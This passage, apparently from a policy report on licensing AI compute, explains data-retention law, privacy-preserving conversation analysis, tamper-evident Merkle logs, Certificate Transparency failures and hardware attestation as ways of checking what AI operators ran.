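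Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, now wants to extend that reasoning. In an opinion of September 3, 2026, summarized in the court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he argued that general retention of traffic and location data could be lawful if companies kept each category strictly separate. He found that a Belgian law failed this test. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and Berthélémy and Lund (2026) criticize it on behalf of digital-rights groups in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*.

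These cases concern telecom companies, but they rest partly on privacy rights that would also apply to an EU licensing law for AI. Under such a law, strict separation of records would make it hard for a firm to find networks like the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic caught by combining network addresses, payments and timing. A law might allow firms to combine records only after an alert about particular accounts, but a coordinated group of inconspicuous accounts might never trigger one.

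Evidence that general retention works is thin. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2020 study in which police could not supply reliable figures on how often retained data was decisive. They also cite a 2026 study of 11 EU countries that found lower crime rates at least a year after retention laws began, apparently because people believed they were being watched. Lawful users of an AI model might also feel watched.

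Civil-liberties groups prefer a "quick freeze," in which an authority orders a company to preserve what it already holds about a suspect. But companies often delete traffic data before police ask for it, two EU agencies warn in a report cited in *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026). A freeze would work better for AI companies that already keep 30 days of text, because the authority would know how long it had to issue the order.

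### Analyzing text without reading it

One compromise is to let software examine conversations and show people only the results. In Clio, one model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that involve too few accounts or conversations. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

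Clio assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that rate a service with a billion conversations a day would have paid about $490,000 daily to analyze them all. Sampling would be far cheaper, but Clio already tends to miss rare events, such as one person asking for help with a weapon.

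Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found a serious weakness in Clio's privacy protections. They showed that an outsider who knew a few facts about a person, and could add conversations to the data, might recover that person's medical history from the published descriptions. In tests on a local copy of Clio, the attack succeeded on up to 65 percent of artificial medical chats, with almost no wrong answers, though the average share of vulnerable chats fell as the dataset grew. Anthropic's outside audit had identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker. Some other systems offer mathematical privacy guarantees and would be a safer basis for anything a regulator publishes.

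A licensing authority could learn from group descriptions which kinds of misuse were growing, but not whom to investigate. When Anthropic uses Clio for its own safety work, it removes the minimum group size and the final privacy check and links the results to accounts. Clio's privacy results therefore don't apply to the version most useful for enforcement.

Newer schemes keep the text under the customer's control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Automated systems look for patterns across a business customer's requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can store the text on their own systems, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, announced in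 September, which sends alerts to the customer. Eligible customers can use zero retention until Anthropic's system is ready.

Neither announcement gives an error rate, so it is too early to judge how much misuse these systems would miss. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. The arrangement suits a bank looking for a dishonest employee or a stolen password. But if the customer itself is the suspect, it controls the evidence and may be the first to learn of the alert. A license that relied on such a scheme would need to require the customer to preserve the relevant text as soon as an alert arrived, and the lab to keep its own record of sending it.

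## Append-only logs: how they work and what they prove

Nearly every record described so far sits on a computer controlled by someone who may have a reason to edit it. An append-only log lets outsiders detect later changes, usually without reading the records, although that person still controls the computer. The method dates from the early 1990s, costs little, and already helps secure web browsing. It can prove that nobody changed an entry after a certain moment, but not that the entry was true or that the operator logged everything.

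### From one fingerprint to a tree

The basic tool is the hash, the short fingerprint that Shavit's scheme takes of a model's weights. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed sending a document's hash, instead of the document, to an outside time-stamping service. The service never sees the contents, and the hash takes no longer to send for a large document than for a small one. If anyone later questions the document, its owner produces it and the challenger hashes it again to check that the result matches the original hash.

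To protect a growing series of entries, a computer can mix each hash into the next one:

*C*ₙ = H(*C*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *X*ₙ),

where *X*ₙ is the new entry, *C*ₙ₋₁ is the previous value and ‖ means "joined to." Changing an old entry changes every later value in this hash chain. The drawback is that an inspector who wants to connect an old entry to the latest value has to work through everything in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one entry in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data.

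A Merkle tree needs far less. The computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until a single hash, called the root, is left.

Suppose an operator logs eight jobs. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so the hashes in this example are whole numbers below 97. The operator combines a left hash *a* with a right hash *b* by taking the remainder when 3*a* + 5*b* is divided by 97.

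| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Job records 1 to 8 | 15, 45, 70, 33, 58, 21, 86, 9 |
| Pairs | 76, 84, 85, 12 |
| Groups of four | 66, 24 |
| Root | 27 |

Record 5 describes the start-up's month of training. To prove that it is in the log, the operator hands the inspector the record and three hashes: 21 for record 6, 12 for records 7 and 8, and 66 for records 1 to 4. The inspector hashes record 5, gets 58, and works upward:

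- 58 and 21 give 85.
- 85 and 12 give 24.
- 66 and 24 give 27.

The result matches the root the operator published earlier, so record 5 was in the log at that time. This is an inclusion proof, and the inspector did not have to see the other seven records.

If the operator edits record 5 to show a tenth of the accelerator-hours, its hash changes to 50. The same three hashes now give 61, then 49, then 55, and the proof fails because 55 is not 27. With arithmetic this simple, the operator could work backward to three false hashes that lead to 27, but nobody knows a way to do that with SHA-256.

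Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, so a proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 960 bytes. An operator running 18,000 jobs a day, the rate in Alibaba's published records, would take about 150 years to log a billion jobs, though chip movements and logins would fill the log faster.

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million entries, made by replaying a record of activity on their department's servers 20 times. One processor core could add 1,750 entries a second, or 10,500 if another machine signed the roots. At the slower rate, one core could log a day of Alibaba's jobs in about ten seconds. The tree nearly doubled the storage needed, partly because it also held labels for searching. The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries but only 32 a second for entries scattered through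 the whole log, because it had to fetch those from disk. An inspector who asked for 3,000 old job records would wait about a minute and a half. Newer software is much faster. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second from a design meant for small devices.

### Comparing the log on two dates

An inspector who noted the root in March will want to check in April that the operator has only added records since then. Suppose the log held records 1 to 4 in March, with root 66, and records 1 to 8 in April, with root 27. The operator supplies the hash of records 5 to 8, which is 24. The inspector combines 66 with 24 and gets 27, so the April log contains the March log unchanged. If the operator had altered record 3 in the meantime, records 1 to 4 would no longer hash to 66, and with a real hash function the operator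 could not find a hash that combines with 66 to give the April root.

This is a consistency proof. It usually takes several hashes, because the older log seldom fills exactly half the tree. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, these proofs grew from about 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the gap between the older and newer logs widened from about two entries to two million.

The inspector needs to keep only the old root, but someone has to ask for the proof. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a root can freely change the entries beneath it. Random checks are enough, as long as every root has some chance of being chosen.

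### Protecting entries from an intruder

A hacker or a dishonest administrator might take over the machine that writes the log and alter entries before their root reaches anyone outside. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, presented a defense against this, based on keys that the machine keeps replacing. An earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps:

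1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, *A*₀.
2. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for the new entry and everything before it. Nobody can produce a valid code without the key.
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash, *A*₁ = H(*A*₀), and erases *A*₀.
4. It repeats this for every entry.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the current key. The intruder can't run the hash backward to recover the older keys, and so can't forge codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has *A*₀ and can recompute every key to check the log. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure.

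Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder can write anything into later entries. Their method makes deletion detectable, but preventing it takes write-once storage. In a 2006 email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey warned more broadly that these logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. An operator that plans to cheat can copy each key before erasing it. Forward-secure keys therefore help an honest operator guard against hackers and its own staff, but they don't help an inspector catch a dishonest operator.

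Schneier and Kelsey also note that none of this is necessary if the machine can send every entry to a safe place immediately. A data center has a permanent network connection, so it could send a new root outside every minute. At 32 bytes each, a year of roots would take up about 17 megabytes. The changing keys would then protect only the last minute's entries.

### Dates and outside witnesses

The times in a log come from the operator's own clock, so an inspector needs independent evidence of when an entry existed. An outside service can sign the root together with the date, but the operator might bribe the service. Haber and Stornetta proposed that each certificate from the service include details of the one before. To backdate a job record from April to March, the service would then have to either insert it among certificates that other customers already hold or invent a chain of false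 certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

*The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and shows one of Surety's hashes printed in the *New York Times* in 2018. A licensing authority could similarly publish every operator's latest root once a day. Anyone could keep a copy, so the authority could not later change a published root unnoticed.

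A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain date. In February, an operator could invent an entry about January's work and get a genuine February timestamp for it. A rule therefore has to limit how long an operator may wait before committing a record, which means sending out a root that covers it.

Even if a log is correctly dated, its operator could keep a second log and show the two to different inspectors. Each log would be consistent with its own past, so the inspectors would have to compare roots to detect this, either directly or through outside witnesses. A witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. Suppose an authority accepts a root only if four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

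The operator should not choose its own witnesses. Haber and Stornetta suggested using the document's hash to select them from a large pool. If a tenth of the pool were dishonest and ten signatures were required, a forger would have to try about 10 billion versions of the document to get ten dishonest witnesses.

### Certificate Transparency

The best evidence on how these logs work in practice comes from web browsing. A secure website identifies itself with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says this attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs.

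A certificate authority usually submits a certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to adding the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. Major browsers reject certificates that don't have enough receipts (at least two). Website owners can search the logs for certificates issued in their name. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial search service, counts 127.4 billion entries, 30.1 billion certificates and 84 currently active logs.

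In 2015 the security company Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domain owners, including Google. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi 2015) reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the public logs. A licensing authority could similarly use a log to check an operator's account of what went wrong.

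The Cloudflare case was less reassuring. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. They appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not act until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first one. Cloudflare sells a service that monitors the logs for such certificates, but the service did not raise alerts for internet addresses. Cloudflare had also not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because there were too many alerts to review. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

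In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) used software to check whether Certificate Transparency can always identify who is responsible for a false certificate. They found that the basic version can do so only if whoever runs the log is honest, because they could issue a receipt and never add the entry. Google's practice of collecting receipts from some Chrome users and checking them against the logs removed that need for trust, but having log users compare roots did not. For a data center, this suggests giving customers a receipt for every job and having someone other than the operator check those receipts against the log.

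In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the affected log.

| Type of failure | Number | Ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| Log issued a receipt but never added the entry | 6 | 6 |
| Log added entries late | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Conflicting roots | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data, a damaged entry or a stolen key | 3 | 3 |

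Most of these failures were accidents. For example, three logs published conflicting roots because their operators had mixed up test and live systems. An inspector who saw only the roots might have suspected fraud.

In 2021 a single wrong bit ruined a log called Yeti 2022. Ayer's monitoring program found that the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not produce the published root (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021). One entry's hash had changed by one bit before the operator signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the damage, because that would have required finding an entry that matched the faulty hash. DigiCert had to retire another log, Nessie2024, after a similar error (DigiCert, 2023).

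Neither Yeti's failure nor the seven earlier ones affected web users, because certificates carry receipts from more than one log. A compute operator could send its entries to two separately run logs. The license would also need a procedure for a broken log, in which the operator freezes it, explains the fault and starts a new one linked to the last good root. Without this procedure, the authority would have to either ignore a failed proof or accuse the operator of tampering.

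Ayer mainly recommends that a log issue a receipt only after it has stored the entry and signed a root that includes it. Together with simpler storage and better protection against configuration mistakes, this would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that a log called Tuscolo2026h2, under heavy load in August 2026, rejected most submissions for half an hour but took no more than 60 seconds to add each entry it accepted. An operator whose log refused entries would have to delay the affected jobs or store the entries until the log recovered, and the license should specify which.

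Logs also have to outlast the software that runs them. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, planned to shut down its older type of log completely in February 2026. The web can retire old logs fairly easily because certificates expire, but an operator with a ten-year retention period would have to move its entries and signed roots to a new system.

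### Logs for supply chains and AI

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group called SCITT that applies the same approach to supply chains. A supplier signs a statement about a product, such as a list of the components in a piece of software. A log service checks the statement against its rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which the supplier can send with the product. This format would suit a chip register, where the manufacturer, carrier, operator and recycler each make statements about the same accelerator. As with certificates, the receipt proves that a supplier made the statement, but not that it was correct.

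Several designs apply append-only logs to AI systems. *Right to History* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to record the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes logging hashes of a grant application and the model's assessment, and a signature from the chip. An applicant could later use these to confirm that the agency had used the approved model and instructions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies when a system can safely confirm that it has saved a decision, much as Ayer does for certificate logs, but its software has no outside witnesses.

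These projects record what a model or agent did, whereas a license would mainly cover which machines ran which jobs, but the same problems would arise. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that can detect changed, deleted or reordered entries, but states that the system does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

A log can omit records even when everyone is honest. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a log that several programs wrote to at once. The log silently lost 9.66 percent of records with two programs writing and 31.32 percent with eight. A large data center has thousands of machines producing records at once. If records were lost before hashing, the operator would have a valid Merkle tree of an incomplete record. As a simple safeguard, each machine can number its entries, so that a jump from 417 to 419 shows that one is missing.

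### False and missing entries

Under Certificate Transparency, browsers reject a certificate without receipts, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. A data center lacks this advantage because a training job runs just as well without being logged.

The operator could narrow this gap by making its scheduler wait for a receipt before it starts a job. Haber and Stornetta suggested something similar for telephone calls. Each call would pass information to the next, so that the timestamp became part of the call. This would be easy for an operator to do, but a dishonest operator could bypass its scheduler, so the rule would work better if the chips themselves blocked unlogged jobs.

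Committing log entries promptly helps even without such chips, because the operator has to decide whether to lie before it knows what inspectors will ask. Suppose the start-up's model causes an accident in 2030. If the operator committed an entry within a minute of the job's start in 2027, and progress entries every hour after that, it could not make the job look smaller once the investigation began. To hide the job, it would have had to falsify or omit entries from the beginning, when the job looked harmless.

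Inspectors can also compare the log with records that the operator does not control:

- **Power bills:** The 5,000 unregistered accelerators in the chip register example would add about 5 percent to the electricity use of a facility that declares 100,000. That should be noticeable if the operator's normal use is steady, but a hidden job on 500 accelerators would add only half a percent. The bill is also better at exposing machines missing from the log than extra work on machines that the log already lists as busy.
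- **Invoices:** The start-up's logged time should match its bill. If the log shows a tenth of the accelerator-hours, either the log or the invoice is wrong.
- **Customers' receipts:** A customer can ask for proof that its job is in the log. If an operator leaves out five customers' jobs and each customer has a 20 percent chance of checking, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Cloudflare's experience suggests that the authority should run these checks itself instead of relying on customers to remember.

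The comparison with the power bill requires a total for the whole facility, and Crosby and Wallach's tree can supply one without exposing each job. Every hash in the tree can carry a label that summarizes the entries beneath it, and the next hash up covers both the hash and its label. If the label is the sum of accelerator-hours, the root commits the operator to a total. If the label is the size of the largest job beneath it, an inspector can ask for every job above a million accelerator-hours and verify that the operator has not withheld any logged job of that size, skipping branches whose largest job is below the limit. The labels are only as accurate as the entries, so the method can't reveal a job that the operator never logged.

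To check records of in-house training, inspectors have only the power bill, the chip register and employees who know what ran. A false description is even harder to detect, because the totals would all match if the operator logged the correct machines and hours but called a prohibited training run a weather simulation. Inspectors would have to examine the telemetry or repeat part of the work to discover the deception.

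### Erasing personal data

An append-only log seems to conflict with privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted. The usual solution is to keep the data in an ordinary database and put only hashes in the log.

A plain hash is not safe enough for this purpose. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, so a computer making a million guesses a second could try them all in about 17 minutes and find the one that matched. The operator therefore adds a salt, a long random number, before hashing:

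logged hash = H(salt ‖ record).

The operator stores the salt with the record in the database, and an inspector needs both to check the entry. When the retention period ends, the operator deletes both, including any backups. Nobody can then use the remaining hash to test guesses about the record, because there are too many possible 32-byte salts to try. Each entry needs its own salt, or two entries about the same person could have the same hash.

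The tree still works after the deletion. In the example of eight jobs, the operator could erase record 6 and its salt but keep hash 21, which is all it needs to prove that record 5 is in the log. An inspector could still see that a sixth record had existed, and roughly when, but not what it contained. The salted hash must also cover account names and network addresses, because anything written in the log as plain text stays there.

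An operator might use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence. To prevent this, the license could require a new log entry for every deletion, stating which entry the operator erased, under what rule, and who approved it. Haber and Stornetta treated a timestamp as invalid if its owner could not produce the document. An authority could similarly treat a hash with no record and no deletion entry as a missing file.

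Crosby and Wallach's labels can also help show that an operator deleting thousands of expired records did not delete too many. If each entry carries the date its retention period ends, each branch can carry the latest such date among its entries. Once that date has passed, the operator can discard the branch and keep only its top hash and label, which prove that nothing in it was still due for retention. In a test on four million entries, Crosby and Wallach kept the 1.92 percent that came from one server and could remove 95.1 percent of the tree. After discarding a stretch of the log, the operator can no longer produce proofs for roots it signed within that stretch, so inspectors have to finish checking those roots beforehand.

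None of this proves that the operator deleted the data. An operator or inspector who kept a copy of the record and its salt could still match them to the hash years later. Salting also does not settle the legal position, since a privacy regulator might ask whether an entry's time and type could still identify someone. That risk is small for a job record from a company with hundreds of engineers but larger for an access log that shows one technician entering a machine hall at 3 a.m.

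## Hardware attestation: tying a log entry to what the machine did

An append-only log stops an operator from rewriting an entry, but the operator's own software writes the original. Hardware attestation gives part of that job to the accelerator. The chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it started with, using a secret key that the operator should be unable to read. Operators can already buy chips that do this. If the chip also signed a count of its operations, an inspector could compare the count with the job record, but counters that could withstand tampering by a dishonest owner are still at the research stage.

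### From the factory key to a pass or fail

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, sets out the IETF's general design for attestation. A machine called the attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier examines that evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider lists the hashes of approved software. Under a license, the attester would be an accelerator and the relying party the authority.

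The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip, or the chip generates one internally. The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the hardware hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
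4. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the certificate is still valid, and compares the measurements with the known good values.

In the second step, no program reports on itself, so a tampered driver can't supply a clean measurement of itself. The nonce prevents the operator from replaying last month's report, but it shows only when the chip signed the report. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may sign values it recorded long before. For example, an accelerator that started in January and was still running in March would return the hashes recorded in January.

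Nvidia fuses the keys into its H100 chips at the factory, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool puts a small program on each server to collect signed measurements from the chips. Nvidia says the program sends them to the company's own verification service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The check runs daily or on demand, and the operator sees a pass or a fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists further details in the result, such as whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate and why.

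In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user outlines the attestation process and lists the driver and the firmware as the items to compare. Passing both comparisons provides no information about the program that a customer runs on top of them.

The customer can cover that program by running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the hardware that the operator's system software can't read or alter. The processor measures the software the customer loads there at the start, and the accelerator attests separately. Intel offers a combined check of both and describes it as more secure than checking the accelerator alone.

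### Adding a signed count to the log

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates tamper-resistant counting as needing more research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

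One proposed design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. This design is easier to protect physically, but nobody has published how much it would slow the system. Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest and weakest option, but it might be enough where operators cooperate.

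Suppose that accelerators had a protected counter that always ran and never reset. A log entry for the start-up's training job could then combine signed and unsigned fields:

| Field | Who supplies it | What an inspector compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's public key | Chip | Serial number in the chip register |
| Hashes of firmware and driver | Chip | Manufacturer's reference values |
| Operations at start and end | Chip | Machine time in the job record |
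| Number of restarts | Chip | Maintenance records |
| Job number and account | Operator's scheduler | Customer file and invoice |

At 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second, each chip's count would rise by about 1.04 × 10^21 over 30 days, for a total of about 10^25 across 10,000 chips. If the operator logged only a tenth of the accelerator-hours, the signed counts would add up to ten times the total implied by its log entry. The counts for the eight chips that failed on the twelfth day would stop at lower values. Their replacements' counts would already include any earlier work, so the inspector would add up each chip's increase over the 30 days rather than its final reading.

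A permanent counter also reveals work done between log entries. Suppose a chip ended one job at 5.0 × 10^21 operations and began the next at 5.6 × 10^21. The operator would have to account for 6 × 10^20 operations, or about 17 days of work at the usual 40 percent utilization.

The authority would need to know when the chip took each reading. Sending every chip its own nonce (a random number used once) would mean keeping track of 100,000 of them. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which many machines share one number for a period. The authority could publish a new random number every hour. Each chip would sign that number together with its current count, and the operator would add the signed report to its log and send out the log's new root. The chip must then have signed after the number was published and before the root was sent out. At 5 kilobytes per report, a year of hourly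 reports from 100,000 chips would fill about 4.4 terabytes.

Baker and colleagues propose "workload certificates" that would also describe the job. When an operator loaded a job, it would declare whether the job was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would sit. System software could then check these declarations and sign the result. An operator might later hide an inconvenient certificate, so they suggest that each chip check that the others in its cluster are following the same procedure. Signed operation counts would also help reveal a missing certificate, because some of the counted operations would not match any declared job.

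An operator would need to keep more than the pass or fail result. Manufacturers revoke certificates and update their lists of approved software, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* notes that the strength of a report depends partly on how current the list was. For an investigator in 2030 to repeat a check from 2027, the operator would have to save the original report, the authority's random number, the certificates and their status at the time, and the reference values. These records would take little extra storage if thousands of chips shared the same firmware.

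### What a valid report supports

| Claim | Support from attestation |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip of this model signed the report | Strong, unless someone has copied its key |
| It started with this firmware and driver | Strong for the time of measurement |
| It performed this many operations | Strong only with a protected counter |
| This customer ordered the job | None |
| The job had this purpose | None from the chip, driver and count alone |
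| The operator has no other chips | None |
| The chip was idle while it sent no reports | None, unless the counter kept running |

The purpose is the hardest of these to establish. A TEE can show that a chip ran a particular program, identified by its hash, but someone still has to read the program to learn what it does. The same training software can produce a customer service model or one that helps hackers, depending on the data. An operator could also attach a genuine count to the wrong customer's job, because the chip has no information about who is paying for it.

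A certificate from the manufacturer shows that a chip is genuine but not that it belongs in a particular data center. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same brand. A licensing authority would face the same problem if an operator forwarded reports from chips at another site. The authority would have to match each public key to the chip register and use visits or remote location checks to confirm where the chip was.

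Undeclared chips send no reports, and an operator can stop a declared chip from reporting by switching the feature off. A license could require an hourly report from every registered chip and an explanation for any gap. Repairs and power cuts would cause many innocent gaps. If one chip in a thousand was offline at a given time, an operator with 100,000 chips would have 100 to explain. Checking the counter when a chip came back online would resolve most of these cases, provided the operator could not pause the counter.

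### What operators can use in December 2026

Fleet Intelligence became generally available on May 13, 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can attest through it. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets only monitoring, so the number of chips the tool covers doesn't show how many attest.

Hopper chips can attest in other ways, such as in the Google Cloud machines described in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which combine an H100 with Intel's protected environment. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company has also extended attestation to network hardware, including its latest switch for connecting accelerators. An IETF wiki page shows that anyone can query Nvidia's reference values for drivers, firmware, switches and network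 cards, so an authority could check a report without asking the operator which software to expect.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considered TEEs unsuitable for attesting large training runs because protected mode did not yet work across several accelerators. It now works across accelerators within a single server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the same server of eight B200 chips with protection on and off.

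| Work on B200 chips | Loss of speed in protected mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four chips, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight chips, tuned software | About 3% |
| Inference with standard software settings | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending instructions to the chip over an encrypted channel. Each instruction took about 16 microseconds to send instead of 3.5. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one package reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. In training, the slowdown comes instead from encrypting the large amounts of data that the chips exchange.

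An overhead of 10 to 13 percent would add three or four days to the start-up's 30-day run. That estimate is rough, since Asad and Grunseid tested one server and the start-up would need 1,250. They did not measure traffic between servers, attestation time or the delay in starting a protected machine. For inference, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead below 7 percent for a small Llama model and close to zero for a large one.

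A licensing authority might avoid most of this overhead by requiring only a verified startup and signed reports, without encrypting everything in between, since Baker and colleagues treat full confidential computing as optional for their workload certificates. The authority might also prefer this approach because Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling tools in protected mode so that they can't leak a customer's data. Protected mode would give an inspector better evidence of which software was running but could remove some of the detailed readings that show what it was doing.

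### Prototypes for evaluations and training

Researchers have also used TEEs to attest the results of tests run on a model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme in which an auditor and a model developer load the model, the test code and the test questions into a TEE, which runs the tests and signs the scores. The scores go into a public registry, while the developer's model and the auditor's questions stay secret. A prototype gave the expected scores for Llama-3.1, but it cost 2.2 times as much as running the tests on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as running them on a GPU. Most of the GPU gap arose because the prototype had no accelerator. The B200 results suggest that a version on current chips would be far cheaper.

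*PAL\*M* (2026) extends this kind of attestation to systems that combine processors and accelerators. It fingerprints a dataset with a hash that it can update one item at a time, in any order. A developer could use it to attest which data went into a training run without showing the data to a regulator.

Two other prototypes deal with the training itself. With *Training Witnesses* (2026), a developer wraps each training step in code that produces a proof of what happened. The proof is too large to keep on the training machine, so the software streams it to the verifier, who would have to store it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) is for accelerators that have no attestation. A protected area of an ordinary processor holds the model's state and sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerator, then recomputes a random sample of the results to catch errors or cheating. It was designed to show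 that training followed certain privacy rules, but a licensing authority could use the same setup to get evidence from older chips.

All four attest only to work that a developer has chosen to submit. To show that no other work took place, an operator would need the complete set of receipts that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. Those receipts could also support narrower claims, such as that a group of chips ran only scientific simulations in a given month. The proposal depends on the protected counter, which no current accelerator has.

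### When the operator owns the machines

Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who want protection from the operator's staff and software but rely on the operator to guard the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Microsoft's and Google's products as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators. Under a license, inspectors want to check the operator itself, which controls the building. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the guarantees of deployed systems. Intel and AMD have replied that their products do not aim to resist physical attacks of this kind.

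That reply is reasonable for a cloud customer but doesn't help an inspector. Birkholz and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns.

Nvidia's documentation describes attestation more confidently, as independent confirmation that systems are authentic and unmodified. The company has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence program so that operators can see what it collects. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, found the underlying protection system hard to examine because so much of it is proprietary. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. When Nvidia expanded the tool's use in November 2026, it said it would continue to check sites in person after delivery. An authority would be wise to make in-person checks too.

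The most direct response is to make physical access visible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that enclosures should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, where seals must reveal tampering but need not prevent it. Some designs would also erase the chip's keys if anyone opened the case, though a high level of physical security could take several years to achieve. Repairs complicate both options. At the failure rate assumed for the chip register, technicians at a site with 100,000 accelerators would open about 14 enclosures a day. Inspectors couldn't attend every opening, so the operator would have to log each one with the old and new seal numbers, and inspectors would check a random sample.

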